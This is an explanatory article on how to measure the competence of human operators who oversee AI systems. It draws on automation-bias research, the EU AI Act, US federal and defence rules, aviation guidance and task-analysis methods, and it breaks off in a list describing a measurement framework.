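# Measuring operator qualifications and human factors in AI system evaluation

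## What operator qualification means and how it differs from competence

In AI evaluation, an operator is a person who uses an AI system, supervises it or reviews its output as part of a job. Examples include radiologists who read scans with diagnostic software, bank clerks who clear transactions that a model flags, and safety drivers in self-driving cars. Laws such as the EU AI Act call much of this work human oversight. Organisations have people work alongside AI systems because the systems make mistakes, and they rely on the operators to notice those mistakes.

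Rules about operators often require qualifications. A qualification is a formal status, such as a licence, a degree or a completed course, that employers and regulators take as evidence of competence. The strength of that evidence depends on the task. A medical degree is strong evidence that someone can diagnose pneumonia, but weaker evidence that they will notice when software that writes fluently diagnoses it wrongly.

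In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system reads each application and recommends a decision, which a caseworker accepts or rejects. For illustration, each caseworker reviews 120 recommendations in a 420-minute working day, and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. Each caseworker therefore sees six wrong recommendations and 114 right ones a day, and has three and a half minutes per file if they take no breaks. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation without reading it gets 95% of decisions right but adds nothing to the AI's accuracy.

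### Qualification, competence and oversight that works

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on the European Qualifications Framework for lifelong learning* (2017) defines both words. A qualification is the "formal outcome of an assessment and validation process", which someone obtains when an authority determines that they have learned certain things to a given standard. Competence is the "proven ability" to use knowledge and skills in work or study. So a qualification records a past assessment, while competence is a current ability. Measuring competence requires a narrower definition, which is the demonstrated ability to do a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions. At the agency, the task might be to reject wrong recommendations at the normal pace and on the normal screen.

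Standards blur the distinction between qualification and competence. ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, according to *Competence*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways. A note adds that demonstrated competence is "sometimes referred to as qualification". (A 2026 edition has since replaced the 2015 one, according to *BS EN ISO 9000 Quality management*, a page of the British standards body BSI.) A manager who reads the note quickly could mistake a certificate for evidence that competence has been demonstrated.

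An operator can hold a qualification and still be misled by an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group reasoned significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician, although everyone in it held the qualification. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may well have helped, but it did not make the physicians safe against bad advice. An operator can also be competent without a qualification. A caseworker who learned the job from colleagues may spot nearly every error and hold no certificate,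 which is why the Council's recommendation includes a procedure for validating informal learning.

Competence does not guarantee that oversight works. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many of them processed notices without proper review because management set targets for volume. The EDPS judged that they had the "theoretical power and understanding" to override the system. Nobody tested that understanding, so this is an inference, but a better exam would hardly have changed the incentive to process notices in volume.

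### Three fields that measure parts of the problem

Human factors is the study of how people perform in technical systems, and the design and testing of systems to suit them. Researchers measure response times, workload, errors and situation awareness in people at work or in simulators. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve papers on oversight, reports that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they can take over. A designer can use that figure to decide how early an alarm has to sound, or whether to hand the takeover to a person at all. CIEHF, the British professional body for the field, intended *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021) for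 buyers and regulators as well as designers.

Industrial engineering analyzes work as a process. It measures the job across many workers and days (how long a case takes, how many people the queue needs, how often work comes back with mistakes) and informs decisions about staffing, pace and inspection. The agency's three and a half minutes per file is an industrial engineering figure. If a proper check takes five minutes, a caseworker can check at most 84 files a day. The other 36 go through unchecked, with an average of 1.8 wrong recommendations among them, and examining the caseworkers would not reveal this.

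Machine learning evaluation measures the model. Developers run it on cases with known answers, count the errors, and use the result to choose between models or decide whether one is ready for release. The agency's 5% comes from a test of this kind. Such a figure may not hold for the model and its user together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, compared physicians with and without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. A benchmark of the model alone could not have predicted the 76%. Both the models and the way physicians use them have changed since, so these scores are out of date.

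### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of both in aviation and monitoring tasks, and notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. In an experiment the report cites, with 2,784 participants, people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

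*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers could read mammograms, but many could not do so reliably when shown a confident wrong answer, which is a separate task and needs its own test.

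Other studies find much less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was correct. Having a first assessment to defend probably protected them, although the earlier study also used a different measure, a drop in accuracy rather than a share of cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and 3.9% in a sample of the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

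Distrust is also a failure, because the goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often people agree with the system is a poor measure of this. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS reads as a possible warning sign. At the invented agency, a caseworker with 95% agreement rejects the AI's output on six files a day. Those could be exactly the six files the AI got wrong, or six it got right.

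### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, gives reasons to think that automation bias stems from the job itself, so picking better operators may not fix it. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, above all responding when something has gone wrong. This takes more skill than average, but operators build skill by doing the work that the machine now does.

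Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that people would forget most of what they were taught in a classroom if they didn't practice it. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act on an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

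Watching an automated system is also hard. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than a person, it is also unclear on what grounds the person should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

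The half-hour limit does not apply directly to office work, because a caseworker who has to decide 120 files a day is not watching a still dial. The argument about practice applies better, because a caseworker who mostly confirms recommendations stops working out entitlements from scratch. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends the argument to AI and adds that machine learning systems are harder to understand than older automation and can change while people are using them. Endsley's "automation conundrum" holds that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

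A more accurate AI can make up for weaker oversight. Suppose the agency's caseworkers have a catch rate of 80%, meaning that they reject 80% of wrong recommendations. If each caseworker sees six errors a day, 1.2 get through. Now the agency buys a model that is wrong in only 1% of cases, and the caseworkers stop paying attention. At 120 cases a day, each caseworker still lets 1.2 errors through. Claimants are no worse off on these illustrative numbers, but the caseworkers no longer provide oversight, and the agency would be wrong to keep citing it as a safeguard.

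### What effective oversight requires

Neither a certificate nor skill is enough for effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
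- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does boredom. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails.
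- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. Their counterexample is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. Competence means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so the four conditions already involve it, and Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone could be effective without it. They also leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that depends on the setting. This is reasonable for a definition, but nobody can test an operator against the four conditions until someone has set the thresholds.

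In September 2025 the EDPS adopted the framework but replaced self-control with agency, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. The change takes account of fear of the consequences of an override, but drops some of the original concern with attention and fatigue, which the EDPS treats elsewhere. The operator profile lists only fitting intentions and the necessary expertise. The document makes the organisation responsible for review time, working conditions and training, and treats explanations and the interface as part of the technical design. A footnote defines an operator as someone "properly trained" who has enough authority to override the system's decisions, which a job title alone does not establish.

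Of the two entries in the profile, a certificate can document only the expertise.

### What training can and cannot supply

Sterz and colleagues point out that training could in principle address all four conditions. The EDPS says it should cover how the system works, its limits, examples of its failures, the procedures and tools for intervening, and the purpose of the review. Practice on real failures seems especially useful, since research that both documents cite suggests it helps people resist wrong output. However, training alone cannot fully meet any of the four conditions.

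| Condition | What training can add | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice with the override | An override that works, and permission and time to use it |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the system's limits and typical errors | The facts of the case on the screen, and time to read them |
| Self-control | Earlier recognition of lapses in attention | A bearable workload and a job that holds attention |
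| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the role demands | Targets that do not punish careful review |

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category. Their training was poor, as the EDPS notes, but caseloads were also excessive, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Even a perfectly trained adviser in one of those offices would have lacked the causal power to change a job seeker's category.

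Good intentions are also hard to teach when workplace pressures work against them. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either a system designed to be fair or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and meaningful.

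## What laws and standards ask of operators

The rules that bind an organisation using AI usually don't set a pass mark for its operators. The main texts in Europe and the United States require competence, training or oversight in general terms. None of those that are free to read sets a number for the operator to reach, such as a minimum catch rate, though some come closer than others. They also differ in whom they bind, which matters because the vendor of an AI system controls the screen and the stop button, while the employer controls the staff, the training and the time per case.

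In the EU AI Act, "operator" is a legal term for companies and public bodies: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. It does not cover a caseworker who reviews recommendations; the Act's term for such people is "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". A provider develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. The invented benefits agency is therefore a deployer, and its vendor is a provider.

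### The EU AI Act: Articles 14 and 26

The Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers AI used to decide who gets essential public services. Article 14 deals with human oversight and mainly binds the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

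- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14(4) requires the product to make these things possible, but it does not require anyone to show that a particular caseworker can do them. Some would be easy to test. An examiner could time a caseworker stopping the system, or show them twenty outputs and ask what each one means. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, and probably the wrong thing to test, because the AI-trained physicians in the ChatGPT trial presumably knew about the bias and were still affected by it.

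Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only number in Article 14, and the Act does not set a share of wrong matches that the verifiers must catch. Suppose each verifier rejects 80% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong match gets past both of them 4% of the time. If both rely on the same high similarity score, they will tend to miss the same matches, and the figure could approach 20%. The Act does not define "separately". It also lifts the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and much of the technology's use is likely to be in those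 areas.

Article 26(2) sets out the agency's own duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Because the provision lists competence and training separately, a training certificate alone should not be enough. The authority and support requirements also partly cover what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. But the Act does not define "necessary". The provider's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to carry them out.

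Suppose one caseworker at the agency has completed the vendor's course and catches three of the six wrong recommendations in a day, while another has no certificate and catches five. Article 26(2) gives the agency no method for deciding whether either is competent enough. The Act currently requires the Commission to issue practical guidance on Article 26, which may eventually help.

The Act is much more specific about the model than about its operators. Under Article 15, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. The agency would receive the AI's 5% error rate in writing, but no figure for how many of those errors people notice. For remote biometric systems, the logs must at least identify the people who verified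 the results. An auditor could use these logs to reconstruct a verifier's track record if someone later established which matches were wrong.

### AI literacy and the new dates

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026, it required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that providers and deployers need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to its recitals, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones.

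Summaries of the change can mislead. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, describes the new duty as supporting a "sufficient level" of literacy, but the official text no longer contains those words. The old Article 4 attached no scale to "sufficient", so it was never a usable criterion for measurement, but an inspector could have asked an organisation what level it considered sufficient and how it knew its staff had reached it. Under the new wording, an organisation can answer the inspector with a list of courses.

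The Omnibus did not change Article 14 or Article 26. For people who oversee high-risk systems, the requirement of competence stands, and an employer cannot rely on the softer Article 4 to avoid it. The Omnibus did move the dates, however. Most of the high-risk duties, including both articles, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply as follows:

- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services
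- from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. If the invented agency were in the EU, started using its AI in early 2027 and made no significant design changes, Article 26(2) might not apply to its caseworkers until that date. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and its softer version since 27 July 2026.

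### The standards behind the Act

The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the Omnibus. The Act states what a system must achieve, and European standards bodies write the detail at the Commission's request. When the Commission cites such a standard in the Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports the first such citation for the AI Act, of EN 18286. That standard covers quality management systems under Article 17, so it gives providers no such presumption for human oversight.

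The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft in the public listings, as the "pr" indicates. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. A copy costs at least 105.20 euros, but the contents list is free and surprisingly informative.

Several of the draft's headings correspond to things that human factors specialists measure. It has clauses on "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", and cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These would need different tests, because someone who responds to alerts has to be fast, while someone who monitors continuously runs into the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described.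 Another clause, "Testing for automation bias", goes further than Article 14(4), which requires only awareness of that bias.

The page numbers roughly indicate how much detail to expect. The clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it both begin on page 21, as does the next topic, the interpretation of outputs. The testing clause therefore takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a full protocol with sample sizes and pass marks, although it could refer to a method published elsewhere. The clause on "manual reviewer competency requirements" also shares its page with other clauses. It is in the part on remote biometric identification, so it seems to serve the two-person rule in Article 14(5). No heading in the list mentions competency requirements for other overseers, such as caseworkers, though one covers training material.

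A buyer would need the full text to learn whether the draft sets any thresholds, or whom the automation bias test is meant to examine. A vendor could test a sample of typical users to find out whether the interface encourages blind acceptance, which would be useful but would not show that the agency's own staff catch errors. The test seems to be meant for vendors, since BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. The agency could borrow the method, but the standard might contain little about the agency's duty under Article 26(2).

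Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these clauses are developed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42105 also addresses human oversight but is not tied to the AI Act. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard dated November 2025, with a comment period that ran until 16 February 2026. ISO may since have issued a final version with different wording. The standard is guidance, so it does not bind anyone by itself, but an organisation may choose to follow it or a customer may write it into a contract. The listing does not show whether it recommends a particular test or threshold.

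### United States

US federal agencies already have to assess the operators of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memorandum M-25-21, requires agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators" so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the AI system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI literacy would not meet the requirement.

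The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits. This applies even if a caseworker approves each decision, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies had a year from 3 April 2025 to document that they follow the minimum practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

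M-25-21 is unusually direct in requiring agencies to assess operators as well as train them. But it lets each agency decide how often to train, and it does not specify what the assessment should contain, what counts as a pass or what happens to an operator who fails. One agency could give a ten-question quiz while another tests whether operators catch errors planted in their caseload, and both could claim to have assessed their operators.

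The requirement has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, although the agency normally has to publish a summary of the waiver. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. It also does not cover state benefits offices, because it applies only to federal agencies.

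The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and open to any organisation. Under its item MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for operator and practitioner proficiency with the AI system's performance and trustworthiness, along with relevant technical standards and certifications. Because the wording applies "assess" to the processes, an organisation could review its training procedure every year, record the review and conform to MAP 3.4 without finding out whether any operator can spot a wrong output. On a stricter reading, assessing these processes requires checking the proficiency they produce, but the item does not explicitly require that check.

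### The Pentagon's test manual

The most detailed list of things to evaluate is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It binds the department's components, and in particular the agencies that test systems under realistic conditions before and after the armed forces field them. Under the heading of human-machine integration, the testers must evaluate, among other things:

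- the tasks that the system and the human are meant to do together, and what might prevent them from succeeding
- usability, and the instructions and resources that users receive
- how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope
- whether there is confidence between the user and the system
- the user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
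- how effective the human-machine team is in operation.

The manual requires testers to collect data on how operators recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is close to what a catch rate measures. It also provides for quantitative "cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" to inform system development.

Other entries are less helpful. The manual lists accuracy, response time and workload, which sound like standard human factors measures, but it defines response time as how quickly the system responds to the user and workload as how much work the system can handle. In one place it counts the human as part of the system, so a tester could stretch these definitions to cover people. On a plain reading, though, a tester could report both figures without any data on whether the operator was overloaded. The manual also lists confidence, but more confidence is better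 only if the system warrants it, and a team that scored highly on confidence alone might be showing automation bias.

The manual sets no thresholds for any of these measures. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, for example to recognise vehicles in images. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", on the grounds that the test procedures for them are not yet mature, and says it will be updated when they are. It therefore does not cover an officer who relies on a language model to summarise intelligence reports.

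### Aviation

Aviation regulators have long treated the crew and the equipment as one system. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out human factors objectives for AI in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. The objectives apply to the company seeking approval and concern the system's design. For example, the system should support the user's situation awareness, and in a team it should help the person and the machine share an understanding of the situation. These objectives are more specific than "competence" and an evaluator can test for them, but they don't include a numerical pass mark for the user.

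In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn this approach into detailed specifications with accepted ways of complying, including for human factors. Under the Omnibus, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but only those in the section that contains Article 14, which leaves out the deployer's duty in Article 26(2). The required link to the AI Act therefore covers design for oversight, while aviation's own licensing and training rules still govern the competence of pilots and controllers.

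The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *OSO 20* is more explicit about evidence. It applies to anyone seeking authorisation for riskier drone operations, whether or not AI is involved. Applicants must carry out a human factors evaluation to show that the human-machine interface suits the mission. The interface must not confuse the remote crew, cause unreasonable fatigue or contribute to errors that could affect safety.

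The evidence must be stronger as the risk rises. The CAA grades operations on a scale called SAIL, and OSO 20 applies from level 2 to level 6. At levels 2 and 3, the applicant can rely on inspection or analysis, such as a specialist going through the screens with a checklist. At levels 4 and 5, the applicant must provide demonstrations or simulations, and must justify that any simulator used represents the real environment. At level 6, the CAA may ask to watch the evaluation.

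At Level 6, the evaluation must also verify that crew workload stays acceptable in both normal and emergency situations. It must assess how well the emergency procedures work, including the delays to expect. It must also check that alarms appear in the right order of priority, because several failures at once can set off so many alarms that the pilot can't work out what to do. None of the free-to-read AI texts above is this specific about what could overwhelm an operator.

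OSO 20 sets no limit for workload or delay. The applicant argues that they are "acceptable", and the authority judges. Instead of the evaluation, applicants up to level 4 can submit flying hours from a test programme, for example 3,000 hours at level 3. This is the one figure in the guidance, and it specifies how much testing to do, not how well the crew has to perform. The evaluation covers the interface and the procedures, so a good result would not show that any individual pilot is competent.

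### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires for the operator | Measure, test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk AI | A system that enables overseers to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers and, in effect, deployers of remote biometric identification | Two competent people who separately confirm each match | A number of people, but no performance level |
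| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | None |
| AI Act, Article 4, as amended | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures that support the development of AI literacy | None, and no duty to guarantee any level |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Nobody, as it is guidance | Guidance on human oversight | Not visible in the free listing |
| prEN 18229-3 | Nobody directly; mainly written for providers | Headings on reaction time, overload, automation bias and the competency of biometric reviewers | A clause on testing for automation bias; any threshold is behind the paywall |
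| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI, with exceptions | Periodic training and assessment, with training specific to the system | Requires assessment, but gives no method or pass mark |
| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Defined, assessed and documented processes for proficiency | None |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | US defence components and their testers, excluding generative AI | Evaluation of how users predict, interpret and react to the system | Names things to measure, but no thresholds |
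| EASA concept paper | Companies seeking approval, as guidance | A design that supports situation awareness and teamwork | Design objectives, but no numerical pass mark for users |
| OSO 20 | Applicants for riskier UK drone operations | An interface that does not confuse or tire the crew; at the top level, acceptable workload, efficient emergency procedures and correct alarm priority | Demonstration or simulation from SAIL 4, but no limits for workload or delay |

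## Turning a written requirement into a measurable criterion

None of the legal texts gives the benefits agency a pass mark for its caseworkers, so the agency has to write its own. For each ability it needs a criterion, which is a measure together with its test conditions and the threshold that counts as a pass. Most of the work comes before anyone drafts a test question:

1. Isolate each ability that the text demands.
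2. Break the job into tasks.
3. Find the judgements inside those tasks and the cues that good operators use.
4. List the errors that matter and the time available to correct them.
5. Work out what knowledge and skill would prevent each error.
6. For each of these, write an observable behaviour, a measure, test conditions and a threshold.

The agency is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

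### Isolating the abilities

One clause often requires several abilities. Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act covers the ability to understand what the system can and cannot do and the ability to monitor it in use. A caseworker might explain the system's limits correctly and still miss an obvious fault on the screen, so the agency needs a separate criterion for each ability.

Legal wording also leaves out details that change what the agency should test. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, lists eight elements that a promise of "human review" must specify to mean much: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing makes a large difference at the agency, because a caseworker who reviews a refusal a week after the letter goes out can only help to repair harm that an earlier review could have prevented.

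### Breaking the job into tasks

Hierarchical task analysis dates from the 1960s, when automation was making industrial jobs more mental and time-and-motion studies no longer described them well. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains the method, which he helped to develop. The analyst begins with goals instead of actions, because people can reach the same goal by different routes, and then splits each goal into subgoals. A "plan" gives the order of the subgoals or the conditions that trigger them. For the agency, the top of the analysis might look like this:

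- 0\. Decide an application correctly with the help of an AI recommendation
  - 1\. Establish what the claimant is asking for
  - 2\. Read the recommendation and the reasons on the screen
  - 3\. Check the recommendation against the file
    - 3.1 Confirm the facts that the AI used
    - 3.2 Look for relevant facts that it left out
    - 3.3 Apply the entitlement rules
  - 4\. Accept, reject or refer to a supervisor
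  - 5\. Record the reasons
- Plan: do 1 to 5 in order, but if a document is missing at 3, go straight to 4 and refer.

For each operation, the analyst also records the input that triggers it, the action, and the feedback that shows the person they have succeeded. Annett thinks people commonly underestimate problems with feedback, and the agency has a serious one. When a caseworker accepts a refusal, the file closes the same way whether the refusal was right or wrong. An appeal may come months later, quite possibly to a colleague. Caseworkers therefore learn little from their mistakes, and the agency can't score caseworkers from ordinary records unless someone establishes the right answers.

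Annett has the analyst ask everyone with a stake in the job what objective evidence would show that a goal has been reached, and what happens if it isn't. When asked for evidence, people often name a working method, such as "opens every attachment". They should instead name an outcome that the agency can count, such as "few wrong decisions leave the desk".

An analyst could keep splitting goals indefinitely, so the method has a stop rule. The analyst stops when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably low. If caseworkers overlook an omitted fact (3.2) on 2% of files, at an average cost of €300 per error, the expected cost is €6 per file. If they enter the wrong reason code (5) on 5% of files, at a cost of €1 per error, the expected cost is €0.05 per file. The analyst should break down 3.2 further, but not 5. The probability and cost are often guesses, but here even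 rough guesses would lead to the same decision.

### Finding the judgements and cues

The task hierarchy includes looking for facts that the AI left out, but it doesn't explain how a good caseworker does this. Cognitive task analysis tries to find out, mostly by interviewing experts. It can take a lot of time and training, so Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed a shorter version for US Navy course designers, with three interviews:

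- In the task diagram interview, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that take thought.
- In the knowledge audit, the expert gives real examples of things like noticing an anomaly or improvising, and explains which cues mattered and why a novice would have struggled.
- In the simulation interview, the expert works through a difficult scenario and explains each decision.

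Firefighters who took part described how they search a building when they cannot see. Their breathing apparatus is noisy, so the crew stop and hold their breath to listen for a victim breathing. A job description would probably not mention this.

The analyst collects the answers in a table of cognitive demands. Two invented rows for the agency:

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
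|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the AI counted a one-off payment as monthly income | The total looks plausible | Checking the sum but not the dates | The amount appears only once on the bank statements |
| Noticing that the claimant's situation changed after the AI read the file | The recommendation looks up to date | Relying on the AI's summary | A letter in the file is newer than the recommendation |

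Militello and colleagues tested their own method and found that graduate students could use it to produce accurate training material. The Navy instructors they interviewed, however, worried that writing expertise down would produce a list of procedures without the skill. That worry is a good reason to test caseworkers on files instead of asking them to recite cues.

Interviews can also miss parts of the work. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) found applied cognitive task analysis informative about uncertainty and situation awareness, but noted that its focus on demanding decisions can overlook duller work that is still challenging. For example, opening the fourth attachment takes no expertise, but a tired caseworker may well skip it, so it helps that the task hierarchy lists that step. Experts may also not know which cues they use. Annett describes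 skilled operators who could not say how they reached an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information at a time showed that they were listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

### Errors, time and knowledge

The agency can now list the errors that matter: accepting a wrong refusal, accepting a wrong grant, and rejecting a correct recommendation. For each, it should note who is harmed and how long the error stays easy to correct. If letters go out at 5 p.m., a caseworker who has second thoughts before then can reopen the file, but afterwards the claimant probably has to appeal.

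An operator's competence is irrelevant if the task can't be done in the time available. A case study from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a plant where a fire could knock out the cooling of a pressure vessel. Operators would have two hours to rig a standby pump before they had to release the vessel's contents, and the analysis had to establish whether they could finish in time. If they can't, setting a pass mark for them is pointless. The agency should likewise find out whether a proper check fits into three and a half minutes before it blames anyone for missing errors.

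The analyst then works back from each error to the knowledge and skill that would prevent it. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout whose notes on taking payment include the need for training in telling cards apart and spotting forged money. To catch the one-off payment, a caseworker has to know which income counts and that the AI sometimes confuses one-off and regular payments. They also need the skill to find the payment quickly on a bank statement. The agency should test the knowledge and the skill separately, because a caseworker who doesn't know the rule needs different help from one who knows it but is too slow.

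### From a concept to a score

Aviation trainers already write criteria in roughly this form. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, ties competency to a prescribed standard, and Airbus training slides add observable behaviours and conditions. But a criterion with all these parts can still measure the wrong thing.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a framework from the social sciences that helps to locate such mistakes. They wrote it for evaluating generative AI, but social scientists have long used this approach to measure abstract things such as democracy and ideology. It has four levels:

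- the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term
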